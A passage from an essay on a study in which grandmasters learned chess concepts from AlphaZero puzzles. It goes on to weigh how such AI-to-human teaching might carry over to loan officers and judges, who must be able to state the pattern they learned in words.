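| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
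| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25 percent to 47 percent. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a small weakness near the enemy king, which let it sacrifice its queen several moves later. The grandmaster had chosen a more natural bishop move and afterwards called AlphaZero's idea "clever". *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the study, also describes a failure in which a player considered AlphaZero's move in a new puzzle but rejected it, apparently because it left the opponent with extra material.

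Schut and colleagues call their study a proof of concept, which seems right, because it had only four grandmasters and no comparison group that studied unrelated puzzles. The players may simply have learned to look for strange moves, although the researchers think such experienced players are less prone to this. The grandmasters seem to have learned concepts that neither they nor the researchers could properly name, and the researchers offered only rough descriptions of them.

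A legal version of the experiment would be harder to run. Suppose a lender's model detects a pattern in voice recordings that predicts default. Researchers could play loan officers pairs of recordings that differ mainly in that pattern, tell them which borrower defaulted, and test them on new recordings. They would need a second group to practise on unrelated pairs, to check that any improvement came from the pattern. They would also have to check that the officers hadn't just learned to recognise an accent, a problem that doesn't arise in chess.

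The lender could at least check the officers' answers against actual repayments, but a court that used a model to learn what counts as "reasonable" care would have only earlier rulings to check it against.

Teaching a judge to recognise a pattern might not be enough. A grandmaster only has to play the right move, but a judge has to give reasons, and couldn't do so without being able to describe the pattern. The teaching would have to continue until somebody could describe it in words that a defendant and an ordinary lawyer would understand. Participants in Ludwig and Mullainathan's study did this when they named grooming as a pattern in mugshots, and a defence lawyer can object to a decision based on grooming.
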